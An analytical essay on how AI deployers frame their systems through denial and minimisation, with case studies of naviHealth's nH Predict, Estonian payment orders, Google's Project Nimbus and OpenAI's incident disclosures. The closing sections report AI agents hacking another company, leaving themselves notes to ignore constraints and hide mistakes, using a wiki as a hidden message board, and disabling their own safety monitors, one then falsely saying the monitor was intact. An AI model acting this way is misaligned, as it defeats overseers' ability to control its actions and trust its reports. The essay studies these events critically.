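# How organisations frame their AI deployments, and whether the framing reduces scrutiny

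## Framing, announcements and scrutiny

Courts, health insurers, hospitals and AI companies now use AI systems in work that affects people who never chose to deal with them. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses or releases such a system, usually describes it publicly in a press release, on a web page or in a reply to a reporter. These descriptions are short and the systems are complicated, so deployers leave most of the detail out. Critics suspect that deployers choose their words to discourage outsiders from looking closely, while deployers say they are correcting exaggerated fears. Either side can be right about a given announcement, and sometimes both are. To tell which, one needs definitions of framing and scrutiny, and a way to compare the announcement's wording with the concern it addresses.

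### Framing, lying and advertising

Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the most useful definition. To frame is to pick out some aspects of a thing and make them prominent, so as to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or credit, and what to do about it. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters who used it treated civil wars abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A frame need not do all four of these things, and many sentences in a text do none of them.

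Selecting some facts to present means omitting others. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked two groups to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Both groups read accurate descriptions, but 72 percent chose the first programme over a gamble when told it would save 200 people for certain, compared with 22 percent when told it would let 400 people die.

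Entman also cautions that communicators often frame without knowing it, so a slanted description does not prove that the slant was planned. He adds that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own ideas to it. A close reading of an announcement can therefore establish how the deployer framed the system, but showing that the framing reduced scrutiny requires evidence about reporters, readers and regulators.

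Framing differs from lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. Under this definition, a statement the speaker believes to be true is not a lie, however misleading. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and some count palters as lies. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. Framing is broader than either lying or paltering because it covers honest emphasis as well as misleading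 answers like Mary's.

Framing differs from plain description only in degree, because every description includes some facts and leaves out others. A sentence saying that a court uses AI to transcribe hearings would be plain description in a user manual, but it becomes framing when it opens a reply to people who fear automated judgments, because it directs their attention to a harmless part of the court's work. Advertisers use framing constantly, but their readers know they want a sale. A deployer's announcement also reaches people who aren't buying anything, such as patients, defendants, regulators and legislators, and the deployer may only want them to stop asking questions.

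### Replies to accusations nobody has made

Much of the vocabulary for these announcements comes from research on companies in trouble. In *Image Repair Discourse and Crisis Communication*, Benoit (1997) argues that to damage a firm's image, an accuser must persuade an audience that the firm is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. Benoit sorts the firm's possible responses into five strategies for disputing responsibility, playing down the offence, promising to put things right, or apologising.

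| Strategy | Forms it takes | Benoit's example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | It did not happen, we did not do it, it hurt nobody, or somebody else did it | Coca-Cola called Pepsi's charges about its pricing "absolutely false" |
| Evading responsibility | Provocation, lack of information or control, accident, good intentions | Sears called mistaken car repairs "inadvertent" |
| Reducing offensiveness | Praising oneself, minimising, distinguishing the act from worse ones, appealing to a larger good, attacking the accuser, compensating victims | Sears described unneeded repairs as preventative maintenance |
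| Corrective action | Repairing the damage or preventing a repeat | AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability after a telephone outage |
| Apology (Benoit's "mortification") | Admitting fault and asking forgiveness | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone affected |

Two terms from Benoit's typology, denial and minimisation, recur throughout the discussion of AI. A denial here is a statement that a system does not do, or is not, a particular thing. Minimisation admits a fact but presents its scale, severity or novelty as small. Some other devices have no exact counterpart in the typology, such as the assurance that a person, not the system, makes the final decision.

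The typology does not presume that an organisation is guilty. Benoit points out that the maker of Tylenol truthfully denied responsibility for poisoned capsules, and warns that false denials and feeble minimisation can backfire. How well each strategy works is less clear. *Prescribing versus describing*, an experiment that compared all five in a single product-harm crisis, found that reducing offensiveness gave the company the best reputation among consumers. But a better reputation does not necessarily mean less scrutiny, because a regulator can still investigate a firm that its customers think well of.

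A larger problem with applying the typology to AI announcements is that Benoit built it for replies to accusations. The accusation is on record, so anyone can compare the reply with it. On launch day there is usually no such accusation. The deployer guesses what people will object to and answers in advance, so the deployer chooses which objections to answer.

Graffin, Haleblian and Kiley (2016) observed that earlier scholars had overwhelmingly studied statements that organisations make after a bad event rather than before one. The main exception they cite is Elsbach, Sutton and Principe's *Averting Expected Challenges Through Anticipatory Impression Management* (1998), which examined billing at three large hospitals and found staff using wording and procedure to head off challenges they expected from patients. Some of the wording was friendly, such as a sample letter that described billing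 the patient's insurer as "a courtesy to you", quoted in *Hospitals Discourage Consumer Questioning of Bills Study Suggests* (1998), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Patients who went on to ask for an audit might hear that it could also raise the bill. Elsbach and her colleagues judged that the tactics often worked, but they relied on letters, interviews and observation, and had no comparison group of patients who received plainer letters.

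Benoit's strategies also apply at this earlier moment. Compton (2024), in *Image Repair, Image Prepare, and It*, analysed a press kit that the World Clown Association issued before a 2017 horror film about a murderous clown. The association denied in advance that the monster was a true clown and praised the wholesomeness of real ones. Compton calls these moves pre-denial and pre-bolstering. He had little evidence of their effect beyond newspaper columns and jokes, and one columnist rejected the denial. A deployer can instead announce its own bad news before anyone else does, a tactic that researchers have studied in experiments.

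### Scrutiny as something to count

Scrutiny means outside examination of a deployment through critical reporting, complaints, audits, investigations, litigation and legislative inquiry. Some comes from accountability bodies, which are institutions with the power to examine a deployer, such as regulators, auditors, courts, inspectors general and legislative committees. The rest comes from journalists, researchers and the people affected.

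Defined this way, scrutiny can be measured by the number and tone of critical stories, the complaints people file, the audits opened, the documents a court or committee compels, and the time between launch and the discovery of a problem. All of these measures are imperfect. People can complain about a system only if they know it was involved in their case, audits depend on the auditor's budget, and a count of stories means little without the number of people the system affects.

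If a deployment attracts little scrutiny, that does not prove that careful wording works. Harmless systems attract little scrutiny because there is little to find, and a faulty system may escape it because few people know about it, however its owner describes it. Nor does a lack of scrutiny prove that all is well. In the hospital case, INFORMS reports that a series of critical articles about billing set off a surge of inquiries to the three hospitals, so the earlier lack of inquiries had depended at least partly on what patients had read.

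Attributing reduced scrutiny to the wording requires a comparison, either between similar systems described in different terms or between readers randomly assigned to different descriptions. The time until somebody finds a problem is useful in a narrower way, because it excludes systems that had no problem. But it also misses faults that nobody ever finds, which are the ones successful framing would hide.

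### Two readings of careful wording

An Estonian case gives some support to both readings of careful wording. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* ran an article about an Estonian project to design a "robot judge". Nearly three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a correction, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry called the article misleading and denied that any such project, or even the ambition, had existed in the Estonian public sector. It said it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges in small claims or ordinary proceedings.

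Later in the same statement, the ministry described a plan to automate the national order-for-payment procedure, a simple process for money claims. About half of all civil cases went through the department that handles it, and the ministry thought the procedure could become "autonomous or automatized in the future". The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) records that, by March 2026, Estonia was issuing computer-generated payment orders for claims of up to €8,000. These orders can be enforced like court judgments. People still decide certain matters, such as which court has jurisdiction and whether the papers reached the other party.

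On the favourable reading, the ministry corrected a false picture. Someone who hears "robot judge" imagines a machine weighing evidence and testimony. A program that fills in an order from the parties' own forms does neither, and may not even count as AI. The ministry also disclosed its plan in the same statement as the denial.

On the unfavourable reading, the statement "No AI judge" is true but doesn't establish whether a person looked at the claim before the order became enforceable. A debtor has good reason to care about that, and little reason to care whether the system that produced the order counts as a judge. The denial was in the headline, and the plan appeared several paragraphs later.

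The 2022 statement was fairly open, since anyone who read to the end learned what the ministry intended. The ministry's later practice is harder to defend. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the official description informs parties of the expedited procedure but does not expressly mention that the initial decision is semi-automatic. Parties who do not know this are unlikely to complain about it.

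### The incentive to overclaim

Deployers also have strong reasons to make their systems sound more capable than they are. Regulators call this "AI washing", which CFO Dive explains as exaggerating or misrepresenting what AI can do in marketing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer deception, accused the startup Air AI of taking millions of dollars from small businesses with deceptive claims about growth and earnings. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but most of it was suspended because the defendants could not pay, and the operators will pay $50,000. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FTC filed three cases over AI-related marketing claims between April 2025 and February 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, began bringing cases in 2024 against investment advisers who had misrepresented their use of AI,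 according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Fortune (2026) reports that private investors have also filed 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years. In a significant majority, the plaintiffs alleged that a company had overstated or misrepresented its AI. Many of the newer disputes are about whether AI systems that do exist change the economics of the business.

A listed company thus has a motive to tell investors that a system is transformative and to tell the public that it is a modest aid to staff. Benoit noted long ago that stockholders and regulators want to hear different things and that firms may send them separate messages, but warned that contradictory messages are risky. Contradictions also help outsiders, since an auditor or court can compare the two messages. Even so, legal pressure seems to fall more heavily on inflated claims than on modest ones. An investor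 who loses money on an inflated claim has a reason to sue and a loss to show, while a patient reassured by a modest description may never learn that there was anything to ask about.

Grand language does not always bring more scrutiny, either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and a large body of news articles and social media posts. It found that people dispute whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike mind, and use these frames to settle who is responsible for its effects. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the same point to policy, arguing that responsibility looks more doubtful when a firm's system is said to have "decided" something than when the firm is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limits. The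 argument is plausible, but it is about language and does not measure scrutiny.

Brookings recommends that lawmakers write that systems "score" or "rank" and reserve "decide" for people and institutions. This complicates criticism of modest wording, because deployers who insist that their software only ranks are following half of that advice. The other half is to name who set the thresholds and who determines how the output affects the result.

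### Setting the assertion against the objection

Without knowing anyone's motives, readers can test whether a deployer's statement answers an objection. They can write down the objection and what the statement literally claims, then check whether the claim could be true while the objection still stands. If it could, the deployer has left the objection open, whether deliberately or by accident.

Writing the objection down can help readers notice when an announcement doesn't answer it. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton showed people clips of a mock political debate in which a speaker, asked about illegal drugs, gave a fluent answer about health care. Only 39 percent could later pick out the question he had been asked from four options, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When the question stayed on the screen during the answer, 88 percent could. In companion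 experiments, listeners rated a speaker who answered a similar question about as highly as one who answered the question he was asked. The experiments used debate clips, not press releases, but readers of a launch announcement are worse placed than those viewers because they have often seen no question at all.

An imaginary housing-aid office might say, "Our software never refuses an application; it only puts applications in order for our staff." This statement can be true without answering the objection that people will go without help because a computer placed them low on the list. If 1,000 people apply each month and the money runs out after staff have approved the top 200, the software has refused nobody, but the other 800 go without help because of where it ranked them.

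The result depends on which objection is chosen. If applicants had feared refusal letters that no person had checked, the same sentence would fully answer them, provided it was true. The objection therefore has to come from people who hold it, through complaints, court filings and legislators' questions, or, on launch day, from the record of similar systems elsewhere. Otherwise a critic could invent an objection that the statement doesn't answer, or a deployer could pick an easy one.

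An open objection may also be wrong. The imaginary office may have enough money for every applicant and staff who read all 1,000 applications, in which case the ranking only determines who hears first. To check, a reader would need to know how many applications the staff opened and how far down the list the money went, but the office's sentence includes neither figure.

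## Denials of what a system does

The imaginary housing office's statement about never refusing an application is a denial. Deployers make four kinds of denial: that they use AI for a task, that the system plays a particular role, that it is AI, and that it has harmed anyone. Each kind can be true and still leave an objection unanswered.

The scope of a denial such as "we do not use AI for this" depends on who "we" includes and what "this" covers. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes an internal standard in which Humana, a large US health insurer, acknowledged that "third parties may utilize Artificial Intelligence systems" in their work for the company. An insurer in that position could truthfully say that its own staff use no AI, even if a contractor's software shapes the result. A deployer can also retire a tool and then say "we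 do not use it" to people whose cases the tool handled the year before.

In a denial of role ("it does not make decisions"), an organisation admits that it uses the system but disputes how much the system matters. The statement is true whenever a person makes the decision, but software can determine a good deal beforehand, including which cases reach that person, on what day, and with what recommendation. Courts make this kind of denial when they promise that AI will not replace judges.

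Some denials are about whether a system should be called AI ("this is not AI, only rules"). Humana's documents tended to use "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", because the company preferred to "put humans in the loop for purposes of decision-making". That label describes an intention, and a patient can't learn from it what the reviewers do with the software's output. Whether a program counts as AI can matter a great deal when a law covers only AI, but it matters much less to someone who objects that a formula ignored her circumstances, since a fixed rule can ignore them as thoroughly as a trained model can.

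A denial of harm ("nobody has lost out because of it") often rests on an average or a final outcome. The Senate staff cite research in which members of private Medicare plans used less rehabilitation care than other patients and did as well or better afterwards. An insurer could quote that research accurately, but the average would not show whether a particular patient was sent home too early. Final outcomes can also mislead, because a patient who wins an appeal may have spent weeks without coverage.

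### naviHealth's "guide"

The best-documented denial of a system's role concerns naviHealth, which manages care for Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more when members use less care. One expensive kind of care is post-acute care, meaning a stay in a nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital after a hospital admission. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020.

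naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay and when she could be discharged.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. A tool from the company naviHealth predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, naviHealth's client Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. naviHealth told the reporters that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". It said that the tool was a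 guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

The objection in Walter's case was that payment stopped when the software predicted it could. That can happen even if a doctor issues every denial, because somebody may have scheduled the doctor's review for that day or indicated what answer they expected. Walter's records suggest a closer link between the prediction and the denial. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that she no longer qualified. One file from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned the company, can't establish a general practice, but it is a reason to ask whom the tool was guiding before accepting the word "guide".

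In July 2023 naviHealth repeated its statement. By then Ross and Herman had internal messages and had interviewed former employees, who said that care coordinators had to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. Several of these employees thought the tool was useful and blamed how managers applied it.

The most damaging evidence came from internal documents cited in the reporters' November article. They showed that naviHealth wanted its case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the tool predicted in 2022, and within less than 1 percent in 2023. The company calculated this across each case manager's patients, so under the 2022 target, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay up to 103 days in total. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one,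 and for filing paperwork late.

UnitedHealth replied that it was false to say naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said medical directors made the adverse decisions and applied Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson added that the target was one of several measures and that the company did not apply it to individual patients.

The spokesperson's point about individuals has some merit, because a target for the total lets one patient stay longer if others leave early. But a single patient who stays ten days past the prediction uses up the whole margin on 1,000 predicted days, or about 60 stays of the length predicted for Walter. Case managers could not deny care themselves, but they chose whether to press for more days or recommend a denial. The target gave them a reason to prefer the prediction, even if everything the company said about who made the final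 decision was true.

### The Senate subcommittee's documents

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry in May 2023, two months after the first STAT article. It obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and its majority staff published its report in October 2024. The report focused on prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it.

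UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute requests rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same years, its denial rate for all care rose from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Insurers had to report only overall figures to regulators, so outsiders could not see the increase in post-acute denials.

| Year | All post-acute requests denied | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | Long-term acute care hospitals |
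|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

Notes in a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described a care coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement after discharge. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied the tool made admission decisions. Subcommittee staff could not establish who had written the notes or for whom.

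A different UnitedHealthcare tool shows more clearly how a denial that software makes decisions can be true but inadequate. In 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. Minutes of an internal committee recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", which the committee attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The Senate staff noted that the minutes did not show the model replacing clinicians in issuing denials, but clinicians who used it denied more requests. If the company's explanation is right, the extra denials may have been correct. Either way, people made the decisions, but the software changed how many requests they denied.

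All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and that people issued all denials. The staff concluded that this "may be true as a technical matter", but that some insurers might be pressing reviewers to follow the software.

Medicare's rule leaves a similar gap. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that regulates these plans, told Ross and Herman that insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay but may not end care on the basis of the prediction alone. The subcommittee complained that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing the assessment of an individual patient, and recommended that insurers disclose how they use such tools. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report the software involved in each authorisation decision because it judged that the benefit did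 not justify the effort.

### What the rise in denials does not prove

It is tempting to read the table as a measure of what nH Predict did. The figures cannot support that, for several reasons.

The rates rose while UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of prior authorisation and giving naviHealth a larger share of the work. Medicare also temporarily relaxed some of its admission rules during the pandemic. It is unclear even when naviHealth's role began. UnitedHealth says naviHealth started some of this work for it in July 2019, while the Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed nursing-facility admissions.

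The table also counts only requests for admission. Much of the STAT reporting was about insurers ending stays that had already begun, and these rates don't include those decisions.

According to a declaration the company filed in court, naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. Denial rates for these facilities also rose steeply. The subcommittee's figures imply about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, and these two types of facility accounted for some 40 percent of the increase. The declaration is in the present tense, so it may not cover earlier years, and it fits poorly with a 2022 presentation in which the tool helps choose a patient's placement. Still, nobody has produced evidence that naviHealth used the tool in decisions about these facilities.

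Humana had also contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing facilities fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. nH Predict alone is therefore a poor explanation for what happened at UnitedHealthcare. This weakens the claim that an algorithm was responsible, but UnitedHealthcare may still be at fault, since managers can raise denial rates in other ways.

### The same statement in court

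On 14 November 2023, the day of STAT's third article, members' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). The judge dismissed most of their claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and a court could enforce that description as a promise.

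UnitedHealth Group gives its most detailed account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026). The company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians called medical directors. Only these physicians deny care, after reviewing the individual patient and "without relying on nH Predict". According to the company, they have never relied on the tool to deny an admission, and coordinators have not used it for any part of admission reviews since May 2023. Coordinators do use it to help schedule checks on whether patients already in a nursing facility still qualify, but they make the final decision on the dates.

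This is much more exact than calling the tool a guide, and it narrows the disagreement. If the physicians decide as the company describes, a patient who clearly still needs skilled care should keep her place whatever date the tool suggests. A borderline patient is at greater risk, because an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. The reference to May 2023 also suggests that coordinators had used the tool for some part of admission reviews before then, during the years the Senate staff examined.

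The plaintiffs asked the court to order UnitedHealth to produce more documents. UnitedHealth objected that a request for the names of the tool's developers rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage determinations. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), the magistrate judge left that question for later but ordered the company to provide the names. The judge also required documents on how the tool works, whether its makers designed it to supplant physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the source code or the underlying data.

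One denial did limit what the plaintiffs could see. UnitedHealth had submitted a declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the court refused them documents about those facilities. The denial reduced scrutiny for a good reason, because it was specific, someone had formally vouched for it, and the plaintiffs could not rebut it.

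The court has not yet determined whether the 2023 statement was true. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), expert reports and the motion to certify the case as a class action were still to come in August 2026.

### Overturned denials

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on the prior authorization requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports an overall denial rate of 12 percent for nursing facility requests, with individual insurers ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent. The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent.

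Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the nursing-facility denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. They reversed 97 percent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in the trade publication Becker's.

Appeals succeeded less often for the other facilities. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reported that insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term acute care. According to Becker's, UnitedHealth denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 71 percent for long-term acute care, compared with 41 and 42 percent at the 16 smaller insurers. naviHealth's denial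 rates across all the insurers it worked for were 68 and 73 percent.

The 95 percent reversal rate covers only denials that patients appealed, which are not a random sample. Out of 1,000 denials at these rates, patients would appeal 180 and win 171. Nobody knows how many of the other 820 would have been reversed on appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the remaining denials more likely to be correct, but some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know how. Even so, insurers reversed at least 17 percent of all their nursing-facility denials after an appeal. Appeals are also uncommon across all types of care. In 2024 patients appealed 11.5 percent of all Medicare Advantage denials and won 80.7 percent of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

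UnitedHealthcare called the inspector general's view "narrow and incomplete" in a statement quoted in Becker's *Senators press UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS on AI-driven Medicare Advantage coverage decisions*. It said reversals often reflect new or fuller information, which is common in complex cases. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, said the reports overlooked missing documents and other administrative reasons for denials. These explanations may be correct. If so, many first decisions were reasonable given the file at the time, but almost every UnitedHealthcare patient who appealed a nursing-facility denial turned out to qualify. An insurer with that record could ask for missing documents before denying coverage.

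UnitedHealthcare also said it approves "the vast majority of post-acute care requests". That can be true even though it denied two-thirds of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, because 83 percent of its post-acute requests in 2022 were for nursing facilities.

These figures don't test the statement about nH Predict, because they cover admissions in June 2024, a year after UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission reviews. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities was 12.9 percent that month, compared with 12.6 percent in 2022. If the tool had been driving the rate, the rate might have fallen once coordinators stopped using it, although habits formed under the tool could have persisted. Ownership may matter more. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) reports that for-profit plans denied 13 percent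 of nursing-facility requests and non-profit plans 8 percent.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), wrote to UnitedHealthcare on 14 July 2026 about the inspector general's findings. They said that the disparities the subcommittee had revealed "either endure or have grown worse". The evidence is more mixed, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care were lower in June 2024 than in 2022, though a single month is too little data for a firm comparison. The senators also used the June 2024 data to question the company's statements about easing prior authorisation since October 2024, but the data cannot test those statements because they predate the period in question.

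The senators' letter asked whether it was still UnitedHealthcare's policy that AI cannot make final adverse determinations. The company could truthfully answer yes, and the original objection would stand as it did in 2023. Other questions in the letter would be harder to answer by denying that AI makes the final decision. The senators asked for the name and use of every predictive technology, the policies that keep such tools from unduly influencing clinicians, and the average length of stay before a patient receives notice that coverage will end. Comparing lengths of stay with the tool's predictions for the same patients would show how closely the end of coverage follows those predictions.

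### Google and Project Nimbus

Technology companies also issue carefully limited denials. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some Google employees objected that the company's technology would serve Israel's military. Google replied that the contract covered ordinary commercial cloud services for government ministries and that the work was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

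This denial does not cover work for the armed forces that is unrelated to weapons or intelligence, though a hurried reader could take it as denying any military use. When the Israeli finance ministry announced the project, it named the defence establishment among the intended users.

Later reporting filled in some of what the statement left out. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* (Perrigo, 2024) described a draft contract under which Google billed the ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military after Hamas attack* (De Vynck, 2025) drew on internal documents in which Google employees pressed for the ministry to get more access to the company's AI.

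Neither report proved that Google's tools were running weapons, so the company's statement may have been accurate as worded. It would be a relevant answer for an employee worried only about weapons, but it never addressed the concern of one who objected to any work for the Israeli military. The documents confirmed that concern.

### Experiments on denial

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner and colleagues found that a denial can damage the person it is meant to protect. Participants read newspaper headlines about people they had never heard of. The headlines accused the person of wrongdoing, asked whether the accusation was true, denied it, or were neutral. Questions hurt the person's reputation almost as much as accusations. Denials did less damage, but still left a worse impression than neutral headlines.

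This finding is a reason for caution on launch day, when most readers have not yet thought of the objection. A hospital that says its new AI system won't ration care may be introducing the idea of rationing. The finding applies less to naviHealth, which was answering reporters who had already published the accusation or were about to.

Experiments on corporate crises have often found that denial protects a company's reputation. *Debunking the Myth of Denial's Effectiveness in Crisis Communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) challenges the practical advice drawn from these experiments. It argues that denial can help a company facing a false accusation but backfires when evidence later shows that the company was to blame.

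That risk is greatest for a flat denial, which a single document can contradict. The statements by naviHealth and Google were narrower and harder to disprove. After three investigative articles and 280,000 pages of documents, the Senate staff still conceded that the insurers' version might be technically true. A company that words its denial this narrowly may avoid much of the penalty that Coombs and colleagues describe, though their work concerned responsibility for a crisis and did not test such wording.

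The denial by naviHealth did not stop the STAT reporters, who later obtained internal documents, and it did not prevent a Senate inquiry or a lawsuit. But the case is well documented because people kept asking questions, so it is a poor guide to denials that did reduce scrutiny.

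## Minimising a system or an incident

An organisation minimises a system or an incident when it admits the facts but plays down their importance. naviHealth instead denied that its tool made coverage determinations. It would have been minimising if it had said that the tool moved a few patients' discharge dates by a day or two. That claim would have been harder to refute, because a critic who disputes that an effect is minor needs a standard for what counts as major.

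An organisation that describes a system or an incident as minor is often right. A hospital can fairly call a fault minor if its dictation software misspelled 12 names in 100,000 letters. The description is much less justified if the hospital checked only 20 letters and found one error. Readers can't distinguish these cases by tone, so they need the number of errors, the number of letters checked, and some idea of how thorough the check was.

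Companies can play down a system or an incident by giving a small count, blaming a mild cause such as a misunderstanding, pointing out that similar things have happened before, or saying that the event did no lasting damage. They can also name some risks and leave out a larger one. This last case is borderline. A company that never mentions risk has not minimised it in the strict sense, because it has admitted nothing, but a company that publishes a list of risks invites readers to think the list covers what matters.

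### OpenAI's published incidents

Many of the test cases from 2026 come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because it published so many of its own failures. They involve agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July the company announced that its agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents of "misalignment", meaning that a model ignored instructions or did things its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

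OpenAI did not play down all of these cases. It labelled two of the four newest "critical". It also reported that an automated grader had failed to flag one agent's behaviour consistently, which a company trying only to look good would have left out.

The total of 19 is harder to interpret. It isn't a rate, because OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, and one report can cover many events. In one of the first six reports, a model in training left itself notes 27 times to disregard its normal constraints. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher described this as relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. That is a fair description of a small number, but readers can't check "infrequent" without knowing how many training runs there were. OpenAI said only that another model had left itself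 notes about concealing mistakes "many" times.

Those six reports came out on 16 September with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy on what the company will disclose. The framework followed an incident that became public in early September, when outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, which it regarded as a kind of misalignment it had already documented.

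This was partly true, since agents had also used outside sites as message boards during the Hugging Face hack. But a repeat of a known fault can be worse than a new one if the company had time to fix it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If they stayed quiet because they saw nothing new, minimisation reduced scrutiny before the company published anything. Outsiders had nothing to examine until the researchers rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history.

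### A "benign" explanation

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents doing routine coding work weakened the company's safety monitoring. Both agents treated ordinary instructions as permission to do this, and one then falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, roughly an agent trying too hard to finish its task. The company also said that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet and was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

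"Benign" describes only the cause of the incident. Once an agent has switched off a monitor, the monitor catches just as little whether the agent was over-eager or deceptive. An over-eager agent might well remove a monitor that got in the way of its task, but over-eagerness doesn't obviously explain the false statement afterwards, unless the agent misreported its work by mistake.

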